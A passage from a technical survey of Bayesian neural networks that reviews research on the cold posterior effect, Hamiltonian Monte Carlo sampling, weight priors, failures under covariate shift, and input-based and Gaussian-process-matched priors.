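where T is the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. Setting T = 1/10 has the same effect as including every training example ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten. As T approaches zero, only the weights with the highest posterior density remain.

Both networks predicted better when the posterior was cooled to a temperature below 1. The residual network improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10, and even at T = 0.0001 its averaged predictions beat both the T = 1 posterior and a single network trained by SGD. The film-review network predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Researchers call the improvement from cooling the cold posterior effect. Bayesian averaging is optimal when the prior and the likelihood are right, so the effect suggests a mistake in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

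Wenzel and colleagues also found that many successful BNNs in earlier work had used cold posteriors, often without drawing attention to it. The cooling came from a programming mistake in one paper and was inadvertent in another. They knew of no published BNN that performed well at T = 1. This partly supports Gelada and Buckman, since much of the practical success of BNNs did not come from the Bayesian posterior.

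However, the residual network reached 88.2% accuracy at T = 1, with a cross-entropy of 0.358. Wenzel and colleagues' SGD baseline reached 92.2%, and guessing would give about 10%. If their samples were even roughly accurate, the posterior predicted worse than ordinary training but much better than chance.

They checked whether their samples were accurate. Their method, stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC), treats the weights as the position of a moving particle, pushes the particle with gradients computed on small batches of data, and adds random noise. If the simulation is accurate, the particle's momentum follows a known distribution, so they tested whether it did. For the residual network, about 99% of the test results fell within their 99% intervals, as expected if the simulation is accurate. The tests measure only the momentum, so they cannot detect whether the sampler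 has missed a region of weight space.

The same checks bear directly on Gelada and Buckman's explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues deliberately made the sampling worse. They removed two refinements, one that adapts the sampler to each layer and one that shrinks the steps before each sample is taken:

| Refinements used | Film reviews, accuracy at T = 1 | CIFAR-10, accuracy at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
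| Both | 82.0% | 88.2% |
| Layer adaptation only | 74.5% | 88.0% |
| Shrinking steps only | 51.3% | 88.5% |
| Neither | 50.0% | 86.9% |

On the film reviews, better sampling raised accuracy from chance (50%) to 82%, whereas the explanation predicts that better sampling should lower it. On CIFAR-10, the quality of the sampling hardly affected accuracy, so good accuracy doesn't prove that the sampling was good.

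### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks

A year later Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled the same kinds of network far more carefully, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which produces each sample as follows:

1. Treat the current weights as the position of a particle, with low energy where the posterior density is high.
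2. Give the particle a random momentum.
3. Follow its path in many tiny steps, computing the gradient on the whole training set at each one.
4. Accept or reject the end point with a probability that corrects for the numerical error of the steps.

SG-MCMC omits the Metropolis-Hastings accept/reject step and replaces the full gradient with a noisy estimate, so its samples are biased. HMC does neither, and if it runs for long enough its samples come from the true posterior.

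The whole CIFAR-10 run needed more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for one SGD network. The researchers used 40,960 training images and a prior variance of 1/5. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 specialized processors. They ran three independent sequences of samples, called chains, from different random starting weights. After discarding the first 50 samples of each chain, they kept 240.

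The table gives their results on the CIFAR-10 test images. The third column is the share of images on which a method's most probable label matches HMC's. The last column is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same label as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
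|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SG-MCMC, best match to HMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SG-MCMC, simplest version | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

HMC beat the single SGD network by about 6 percentage points and the ensemble by about 1. It also had the best accuracy and test likelihood on CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. On five small regression datasets, it usually matched or beat the alternatives. These results contradict Gelada and Buckman's remark that ensembles consistently do better, at least when the BNN's posterior is sampled this carefully.

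Izmailov and colleagues showed that the posterior beats SGD when both learn from the same images without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting the training images. They did not show that it beats the best ordinary training. Wenzel and colleagues' SGD baseline, which used augmentation and all 50,000 training images, reached 92.2%, compared with 89.6% for HMC.

HMC did less well on calibration. SGD was very overconfident, while HMC and the other averaging methods tended to be slightly underconfident. Deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference had the best-calibrated probabilities on CIFAR-10.

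### Sensitivity to the Gaussian prior

The choice of prior over weights mattered surprisingly little. Izmailov and colleagues varied the variance of the Gaussian prior using shorter chains. Very small variances hurt performance, but every variance they tried beat SGD on both CIFAR-10 and the film reviews. Replacing the Gaussian with other distributions also changed little on the film reviews:

| Prior on each weight | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
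|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | −0.317 |
| Logistic, which allows more large weights | 86.9% | −0.304 |

They suggest that a large prior variance makes nearly every sampled network extremely confident, so increasing the variance further changes nothing. The average of the networks' predictions can still be sensible. If 80 of 100 networks are certain that a picture shows a cat and the other 20 are certain it shows a dog, the BNN gives "cat" a probability of 80%. On individual test images, they saw a chain switch between near-certainty in the right label and near-certainty in a wrong one.

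Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the prior over weights does. The comparison supports this for the weight priors they tried, all of which have mean zero and treat the weights as independent.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

HMC is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run. To check convergence, Izmailov and colleagues used R̂, a standard statistic that compares variation between chains with variation within them. A value near 1 means that the chains give similar results. With three chains of this length, a value below 1.1 means that the standard deviation of the chains' averages is less than about 28% of the spread within a chain.

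They computed R̂ for the predicted class probabilities and for the weights. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. It was also low for most of the weights, but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over weights.

Critics could still point out that chains can make similar predictions without visiting regions of weight space in proportion to their posterior mass. They might spend too much time in small regions at the expense of large ones. If simple functions occupy the largest regions, as the draws from the prior suggest, the chains would then underrepresent the functions that should generalize best.

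Large R̂ values for the weights do not prove that this happened. Hidden units can swap places without changing the function, so a unit that detects vertical edges may be the third in one chain and the seventh in another. Individual weights would then differ greatly between chains, even if the chains represented the same functions equally well. The predictions would be biased only if the chains failed to move between regions of weight space that correspond to different functions.

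Small R̂ values do not rule out such a failure either. Suppose that one region holds 99% of the posterior mass, but all three chains start on slopes leading into another region that holds the remaining 1%. The chains would agree closely, and R̂ would be near 1 for both predictions and weights. HMC follows gradients, as training does, so the chains may have reached regions that training favours rather than those with the most mass. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that a sampler can always miss regions containing most of the posterior mass.

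It is hard to say whether any error in HMC made its predictions better or worse than the true posterior's. The true posterior would predict better if the chains missed large regions of simple functions, and worse if they missed large regions of functions that fit the data but generalize badly. In the second case, Gelada and Buckman could still be right. Predictions did not get worse as the chains ran longer, which makes that case less likely, because chains within reach of a much larger volume of bad solutions should have drifted into it. Performance on CIFAR-10 rose slowly and levelled off after about 50 samples, and on the film reviews there was no trend. This does not rule out bad regions that the chains could not reach.

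The PAC-Bayes calculation for MNIST and the guess-and-check experiments avoid this problem. Both found a preference for functions that generalize, but on easier tasks than CIFAR-10.

### Cold posteriors and data augmentation

With HMC, Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of a cold posterior effect. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and likelihood than any other temperature they tried, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. To find out why Wenzel and colleagues had seen something different, they reran the earlier code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. They also compared batch normalization, which makes a network's output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with filter response normalization, which does not:

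| Normalization | Data augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the data were augmented and hurt when they were not, regardless of normalization. These runs used the SG-MCMC sampler, so poor sampling cannot be the main reason cooling helped on CIFAR-10. If it were, cooling should still have helped when only the augmentation was removed.

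Augmentation causes trouble because it does not fit into Bayes' rule. A flipped photograph is neither a new independent example nor a repetition of the old one, so it is unclear how much it should add to the likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues find it reasonable to lower the temperature, since augmentation effectively provides more data. Wenzel and colleagues had interpreted augmentation as averaging the log-likelihood over the random changes to an image, and their analysis suggested leaving the dataset size unchanged.

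Wenzel and colleagues also tested the residual network without augmentation or batch normalization. Accuracy was 87.1% at T = 1 and 87.8% at T = 0.0193, while cross-entropy was nearly the same, at 0.392 and 0.393. They called the experiment slightly inconclusive. Without augmentation, cooling seems to help or hurt a little depending on details of the setup, but the large gain disappears in both studies.

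Augmentation does not explain every case. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the film-review network in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments had a cold posterior effect without augmentation. That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1 when they ran the published code with its default settings, while Wenzel and colleagues had reported about 81%. Noci and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence. In them, augmentation, artificially curated labels and a bad prior each produced the effect on its own. Noci and colleagues conclude that cold posteriors are unlikely to have a single cause or a simple fix.

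### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

A second explanation concerns how people build image datasets. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, notes that the creators of CIFAR-10 told their labellers to leave out doubtful images, and that ImageNet accepted an image only when several labellers agreed. Suppose that S people label each image independently and that it enters the dataset only if they all agree. If a network with weights w gives each person's label y the probability p(y | x, w), the probability that all S people choose y is

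p(y | x, w)^S

The probability that all S labellers agree on a label is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power S, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood to a temperature of 1/S. If there are three labellers and the network gives "cat" a probability of 90%, the probability that all three choose "cat" is 0.9³, or 73%. Each retained label therefore counts as three pieces of evidence. Cooling the likelihood alone differs from cooling the whole posterior, but with a Gaussian prior, changing the prior variance can make up the difference.

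In simulations where he knew the correct model, Aitchison found that T = 1 was best without curation, and that with curation the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S. He then turned to Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers, and compared 12,500 randomly chosen images with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about three on the curated images but by only about 20% on the random ones.

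Aitchison also used CIFAR-10H, which supplies about 50 human labels for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. When he trained on these images with one label each, he found a strong cold posterior effect, which almost vanished when he used all 50 labels. This result fits his theory but would also fit many others. When 50 labels agree, including them all multiplies the log-likelihood by 50, which is the same as cooling the likelihood to T = 1/50. Any posterior that benefits from cooling should benefit less from further cooling, whatever the original cause.

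Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on a real curated dataset, which went against the theory. They could produce the effect by curating data artificially and varying how strict the curation was. Curation can therefore cause cold posteriors, but it does not always do so in practice.

*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that common BNN priors greatly overestimate the randomness in the labels (aleatoric uncertainty). This argument is more general because it does not depend on how the images were selected. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 80% for a clear photograph of a cat, it implies that one in five new labellers would choose something else. In reality, almost all of them would choose "cat". A model that overestimates label noise learns too little from each label, and cooling the posterior makes it learn more.

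Noci and colleagues note that Adlam and colleagues showed that a cold posterior effect can occur in Gaussian-process regression when the model overestimates the noise. The exact posterior has a formula there, so no sampling error is involved.

### The prior as a suspect

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior for several reasons. Single networks drawn from the N(0, I) prior put nearly all images in the same few classes. The cold posterior effect remained at every prior variance they tried, and in fully connected networks it became stronger as they added layers or units. But their CIFAR-10 experiments normally used data augmentation, which later turned out to matter most there, so these tests did not separate its effect from the prior's.

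Noci and colleagues designed a more direct test using random subsets of the training data. The log-likelihood is a sum over n training examples, while the log-prior appears once, so the prior has more influence when n is small. If a bad prior causes the effect, the best temperature should be lower for smaller subsets. The curation theory predicts the same best temperature for every subset, because all the labels went through the same selection. They wrote that their results strongly linked the effect to the prior.

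Changing the prior should then reduce the cold posterior effect, and sometimes it does. Fortuin and colleagues tried heavy-tailed priors, which make large weights less improbable than a Gaussian does. Five standard deviations from zero, a Gaussian density is about 4 millionths of its peak, while a Laplace density with the same variance is about 8 ten-thousandths of its peak. According to Noci and colleagues' summary of the findings, heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and reduced the effect in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, they removed the effect but improved performance less. Priors that correlate the weights improved the performance of convolutional networks without reducing the effect.

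That last result shows that the size of the cold posterior effect is a poor measure of how good a prior is. A prior can improve predictions even when cooling would improve them further, or remove the need for cooling without improving predictions much.

The cold posterior effect also points to a different defect from the one Gelada and Buckman had in mind. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, a 2024 thesis, shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning it does not fit the data closely enough. With a generalization-agnostic prior and clean labels, the posterior would contain only functions that fit the training set perfectly, most of them wrong on other inputs. It would generalize badly without underfitting, and counting the same labels ten times would not rule out any of those functions.

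### Can another model replace cooling?

Using a cold posterior can be consistent with Bayesian principles if it is the ordinary posterior of some other model. Wilson and Izmailov argued that it is the ordinary posterior under a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that this argument is mistaken because class probabilities raised to the power 1/T no longer sum to one. With T = 1/2, for instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82.

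One can assign the missing 0.18 to an extra outcome that never occurs in the data. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this as non-Bayesian because the model would give probability to something known to be impossible. In Aitchison's theory, however, the extra outcome is that the labellers disagree, so the image never enters the dataset. With two labellers, the probability of this is exactly 0.18.

Another way to repair the argument is to rescale the sharpened probabilities and put the leftover factor into the prior. If Z(x, w) is the sum of p(y | x, w)^(1/T) over the classes y, then

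p(w) × ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)^(1/T) = [p(w) × ∏ Z(xᵢ, w)] × ∏ [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)^(1/T) / Z(xᵢ, w)]

The second bracket on the right is a proper likelihood. The first acts as a new prior that favours weights giving confident predictions on the training inputs, whatever their labels. With T = 1/2 and two classes, Z is about 0.98 for a prediction of 99% and 0.5 for a prediction of 50%. Over 100 images, the new prior therefore favours a network that is always 99% sure by a factor of about 10²⁹ over one that always predicts 50%.

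*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* similarly treats cold posteriors as proper Bayesian posteriors with a different combination of prior and likelihood, which would make tuning the temperature a way of choosing a better model. Adlam and colleagues are more cautious. They prove that a modified prior can reproduce any temperature in Gaussian-process regression, but say that classification has no direct equivalent. The two positions are compatible because the rescaling above changes the likelihood as well as the prior.

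### How approximations can mislead

Mean-field variational inference can make a BNN seem to predict worse than it would with its exact posterior. The method gives each weight an independent Gaussian, so it cannot represent correlations between weights. In wide networks, those correlations may contain nearly everything the network has learned. For fully connected networks with activations such as tanh, and with Gaussian observation noise of constant variance, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as width grows, so the data stop having any effect in the limit. The known bounds on the rate of convergence are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size, and the result need not hold for other activations, including ReLU.

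The network of multiplied weight pairs from Kobialka and colleagues shows why. Suppose it has 10,000 pairs, as before, but the data now fix the slope at 100, give or take 1. The exact posterior constrains the slope through tiny correlations within the pairs, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior is only about 4.6 nats. A mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can make the sum of 10,000 products almost constant only by shrinking the variances of the individual weights, which takes a divergence of at least 36,000 nats. Variational inference balances the fit to the data against this divergence, so unless a better fit raises the expected log-likelihood by tens of thousands of nats, the best approximation stays near the prior and leaves the slope uncertain.

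A BNN that predicts badly with mean-field inference may therefore still have a good posterior. Mean-field inference did not collapse in this way in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, where it started from an SGD solution and reached 86.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, its predictions were further from HMC's than those of the other approximate Bayesian methods.

Approximations can also make a BNN look better than its posterior, as Gelada and Buckman suspected. A method that stays close to one SGD solution inherits SGD's biases, whatever the prior. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* warns that approximations with only one or a few peaks risk understating uncertainty, although the debate about cold posteriors has raised the possibility that such narrow distributions generalize better. On deliberately corrupted images, several approximate methods were more accurate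 than HMC.

Deep ensembles are the most disputed case. The HMC study gives some support to Wilson and Izmailov's view that deep ensembles are approximate Bayesian averages. The ensemble of 50 networks matched HMC's labels about as often as the simplest SG-MCMC sampler did, and much more often than mean-field inference. But the ensemble's labels differed from HMC's on more than 8% of the test images, while labels from separate HMC chains differed from each other on 6%.

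An ensemble and HMC are also different methods, even when their predictions are similar. An ensemble averages its trained networks equally, so a region of weight space counts according to how often training ends there, whereas in the posterior it counts according to its mass. The two agree only if training reaches regions in proportion to their posterior mass, and the guess and check experiments showed that it does not for small training sets. An ensemble's good accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the prior than HMC's.

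### What accurate samples imply about the prior

The probability that a BNN gives to a test label is a ratio of marginal likelihoods, so we can use accurate posterior samples to measure the prior's preference at unseen inputs. In the clean CIFAR-10 experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, the cross-entropy at T = 1 was 0.392, so the right label of a test image had a geometric mean probability of 68%, compared with 10% under a blind prior. That is about 19 times the average probability left for each of the nine wrong labels. For the film reviews, the log-likelihood under HMC was −0.311, which corresponds to 73%, compared with 50% under a blind prior.

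If the samples represent the posterior, the standard prior is not so generalization-agnostic that a BNN would be useless on these two tasks. Among networks that fit the training data, those that label a new example correctly usually have more prior mass than those that label it wrongly. HMC's accuracy of 89.6% with ten classes means that the correct label had the highest predicted probability for about nine in ten test images.

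The inference depends on the chains having found the important regions of the posterior, and it is stronger evidence about the networks than about the Gaussian prior. Residual networks predicted well with every prior variance tested, so the architecture is probably the main reason for the good predictions. The prior could also be improved. With data augmentation and a temperature of 0.1, the same kind of network gave the right label a typical probability of 75%, compared with 68%, so knowledge that the standard prior lacks, such as the fact that a flipped cat is still a cat, can improve predictions.

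## Where does the standard prior give no useful guidance, and can other priors supply it?

The HMC experiments tested BNNs on images and reviews much like their training data, but performance can change sharply when the inputs change. When the CIFAR-10 test images were pixelated into coarse blocks, at the highest of five intensities, the 20-layer residual network sampled with HMC labelled only 44% of them correctly. A single network trained in the ordinary way labelled 69% correctly, although it was more than 5 percentage points less accurate than the HMC network on clean images.

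Pixelation is a covariate shift because it changes the inputs but not the correct labels. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) attributes such failures to weights that the training data do not constrain. Wilson, a co-author, had previously defended BNNs against Gelada and Buckman.

### A pixel that is always black

In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is always 0. Consider a linear unit with output

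f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₂ is a corner pixel and both weights have independent N(0, 1) priors. During training w₂x₂ is always 0, so the likelihood depends only on w₁:

p(w₁, w₂ | D) ∝ p(D | w₁) p(w₁) × p(w₂)

The posterior of w₂ is therefore still N(0, 1), however many images D contains.

Suppose the data fix w₁ at 1 and the sign of f is the label. At a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, a posterior draw outputs 1 + 3w₂, which is positive with probability 63%. At x₂ = 30, the probability is 51%. Training with weight decay looks for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the setting with the highest posterior density. This solution has w₂ = 0, because the Gaussian prior peaks there, so it outputs 1 in both cases. Izmailov and colleagues found that training without weight decay was still competitive on corrupted images, since weights like w₂ then stay at their small starting values.

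In this linear unit the BNN's average output is also 1, so its prediction is less confident but the label is still correct. In a nonlinear unit, the average can be wrong too. If a ReLU follows the sum and the input is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, the MAP solution outputs 0, but the posterior average of max(0, 3w₂) is about 1.2, because the ReLU removes the negative values that would have cancelled the positive ones. Later layers then receive a signal that was absent in training.

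Small disturbances to many pixels add up in the input to each hidden unit. In their MNIST experiments, Izmailov and colleagues used a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and, in one test, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. If 100 always-black pixels receive that noise, the input to each hidden unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3.

### Where Gelada and Buckman were right

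For inputs with bright corners, the prior has the defect that Gelada and Buckman described. Let g be the function with w₂ = 0, which is correct if the corner has nothing to do with the label, and h the function with w₂ = −1. Both fit every training image, and their prior densities differ by a factor of only about 1.6, but h gets the test input with x₂ = 3 wrong. Adding up the other functions does not correct the prediction here, because every positive w₂ has a negative counterpart with the same density. W(x) stays at 37% of the total however large D grows, as long as every corner pixel in D is black.

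The prior gives no useful guidance only in directions that the training data do not constrain. It can still favour functions that perform well on ordinary test images, whose corners are black like those of the training images.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to "I have little idea" about an image that is still clearly recognizable. This answers a possible defence of the BNN's 63%, that it is honest because the training images contain no information about what a bright corner means. People know that specks in the corner do not turn a 2 into a 7, but an independent Gaussian prior does not include this knowledge. The MAP solution is unaffected by the corner only because the prior happens to peak at zero.

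### Any linear dependency will do

Two neighbouring pixels that always have equal values in the training data cause the same problem as a black pixel. The training outputs depend on their weights only through the sum w₁ + w₂, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels differ by d, the unit's output shifts by (w₁ − w₂)d/2. Under N(0, 1) priors, this shift has a standard deviation of 0.71d.

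In general, suppose every training input satisfies

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ = 0

for some constants whose squares add up to 1. Then, for each unit in the first layer, the combination c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ of its incoming weights has a posterior equal to its prior. The proof rotates the axes so that one of them points along c. A Gaussian with the same variance in every direction looks the same after the rotation, and the inputs are always zero along the new axis, as with the black pixel. If the sum always equals some other constant, the unit's offset joins the combination and the result still holds.

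Convolutional layers apply each filter to small patches, so the dependency has to hold for every patch of every training image. Moving a digit sideways hardly changes which patches occur, and a convolutional BNN performed well on images shifted this way. Gaussian noise adds variation in all directions, so it breaks every dependency.

Izmailov and colleagues checked the explanation by ranking directions in MNIST by how much the training images vary along them. Weights sampled by HMC were distributed almost exactly like the prior in the directions with the least variation, where the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions hurt the BNN but barely affected the MAP solution, while noise along the 50 most variable directions hurt both about equally.

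### The corruption experiments

The table gives test accuracy on MNIST for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units:

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Change of scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
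| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68% | 70% | 63.3% |

The three methods are almost equal on clean images, but HMC is far behind on the noise and brightness corruptions. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,200 raised HMC's accuracy on brightness only from 22.3% to 23.4%.

Mean-field inference does better than exact inference on corrupted images because its approximation is inaccurate. When two pixels are always equal, the exact posterior fixes the sum of their weights but leaves the difference free. This requires the weights to be correlated, which the mean-field approximation cannot represent. It instead gives both weights a small variance, which also keeps their difference small. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average several approximate MAP solutions. The success of approximate BNNs on corrupted images is therefore poor evidence of how well the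 exact posterior would handle them.

Changing the test dataset can have the same effect. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST classified photographs of house numbers, BNNs were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than either a MAP solution or a deep ensemble. Fully connected networks did not have this gap. When models trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on STL-10, another set of photographs with nine of the same classes, BNNs did better than the MAP solution but worse than the ensemble.

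Heavy-tailed priors did not solve the problem, since they also treat the weights as independent. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 shrinks the unconstrained weights. This improved performance on some kinds of noise but worsened it on brightness and stripes, with no significant improvement on average.

With very little data, the same mechanism can affect ordinary test images. Fifty MNIST images with 784 pixels each leave at least 734 directions with no training signal, and new digits vary along some of them. Izmailov and colleagues measured these accuracies on clean test images:

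| Training images | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

A different failure occurs when the training data constrain the weights but favour the wrong feature. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the class of every training image but not of the test images. A convolutional BNN with a Gaussian prior scored 64.3%, compared with 48.6% for MAP and 73.0% for an ensemble. A network can fit the training data by relying on these pixels, just as it can learn to identify cows by the grass behind them.

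### Does uncertainty rise on unfamiliar inputs?

A BNN that makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs is more useful if it is uncertain about them. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this uncertainty, although researchers often assume it will arise, because networks that agree on the training data should disagree elsewhere. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) show the lack of a guarantee with a simple example. Suppose a prior allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data single out one of them, no uncertainty remains at any input, including those nothing like the training data.

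Predictions away from the data depend on the function prior. In a Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two inputs, uncertainty falls near the training inputs and returns to its prior level far from them, as people hope. For example, after one noiseless observation, the variance of the output at distance r from the observed input is 1 − exp(−r²). This is 0 at the observed input, 0.22 at r = 0.5 and practically 1, the prior variance, at r = 3.

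The function prior of a wide ReLU network has a variance that changes from input to input, and its correlations do not measure how far apart inputs are. A ReLU network without offsets is an extreme case, because multiplying the input by 10 also multiplies the output by 10. If the data determine the output for some image, they also determine it for a version ten times as bright, so the BNN has no uncertainty about the brighter image even though it is very unfamiliar.

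Henning and colleagues compared the two priors on a two-dimensional problem where exact calculation is possible, and found the ReLU prior visibly less suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. HMC on finite networks gave similar results even at moderate widths, so approximation error is not the main explanation.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, extended the study to MNIST, training infinitely wide ReLU networks to separate pairs of digits. They compared the clothing picture on which the BNN was most certain with the digit test image on which it was least certain, and found that it was much more certain on the clothing. This shows that the two ranges of certainty overlap, but not how often the BNN is more certain on clothing than on digits.

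Networks with cosine units have a kernel close to the distance-based kernel, and on low-dimensional problems their uncertainty rose away from the data. The weight prior also matters, since the same network fitted the training points under two Gaussian priors, one scaled to the width and one not, but gave very different uncertainties beyond them.

High uncertainty away from the data may also conflict with good generalization. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a periodic function using the distance-based kernel and a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had a lower average test error (0.014 against 0.029, though with considerable spread) and a higher marginal likelihood. It also stayed confident far outside the training range. That confidence is justified if the pattern continues, but it means the uncertainty can't be used to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

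The black pixel involves a similar trade-off. A random weight on that pixel ruins the prediction when the corner lights up, but it also makes posterior samples disagree, which is a sign that something has changed. Setting the weight to zero restores the prediction but also removes that disagreement.

Newer evidence is more favourable to BNNs when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian and four non-Bayesian scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. With at most 5,000 training examples from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. This is compatible with the earlier criticism, because a score can do better than others without being reliable on every kind of unfamiliar input. D'Angelo and Henning propose a harder test in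 which inputs are generated on which the BNN is certain, then checked for whether they look like the training data.

### A prior built from the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues' own remedy makes the prior narrow in the directions that caused the trouble. They compute the covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs and give the first-layer weights of each unit the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. For two pixels that are always equal, each with variance v, the prior variance is 2αv + ε along the direction in which they vary together and only ε along the direction in which they would differ. For convolutional layers, Σ is the covariance of the patches. The other layers keep the usual Gaussian prior.

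This prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. It assumes that a direction in which the inputs never vary is irrelevant to the label. That is reasonable for noise in the corner of a digit image, but would be wrong for a warning light that was off throughout training and later came on.

With this prior, BNNs became competitive with deep ensembles of ten networks on corrupted images, for the fully connected network on MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It did not help with the ten misleading pixels, because those pixels vary a lot in training and so receive a wide prior.

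It also did little for the convolutional network on bright or foggy MNIST images, where every pixel shifts by roughly the same amount c. A filter's output then shifts by c times the sum of its weights, so Izmailov and colleagues tried a second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It matched or beat the MAP solution on all the MNIST corruptions except impulse noise and edges only. But they designed it after seeing which corruptions caused problems, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on a new kind of shift. Both priors also apply only to the first layer, although a hidden unit that outputs zero for every training input leaves the next-layer weights attached to it unconstrained in the same way.

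### Matching a Gaussian process

A second approach is to decide what the functions should look like and then find a weight prior that produces them. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use a Gaussian process as the target and adjust the weight prior as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs at which to compare functions.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process and from the BNN prior, and record their values at those inputs.
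3. Train a second network to give the two sets of draws average scores that are as far apart as possible, with a limit on how steeply its score can change.
4. Adjust the BNN prior to reduce the gap, and repeat.

The largest gap that any such scoring function can achieve is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far draws from one distribution would have to move to become draws from the other. The procedure needs only random draws, so it works without a formula for the BNN's function prior. The simplest version adjusts two variances per layer, one for the weights and one for the offsets. A more flexible version draws those variances from a distribution and adjusts that distribution.

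Tran and colleagues sampled the posteriors with a stochastic-gradient method and reported these accuracies on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation:

| Prior or method | LeNet-5 | VGG16 | 20-layer residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) on every weight | 74.65% | 81.47% | 85.34% |
| The same prior, cooled posterior | 74.08% | 82.25% | 87.70% |
| Gaussian, variances matched to the target | 75.15% | 83.34% | 86.86% |
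| Random variances, unmatched | 75.22% | 86.03% | 87.26% |
| Random variances, matched to the target | 76.51% | 87.03% | 88.20% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 71.13% | 81.96% | 87.77% |

Matching improved every network, with or without random variances, but much of the total gain came from making the variances random. For VGG16, a deep convolutional network, random variances alone added 4.6 percentage points, and matching then added 1.0. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the residual network with matched random variances beat the deep ensemble at all five corruption intensities.

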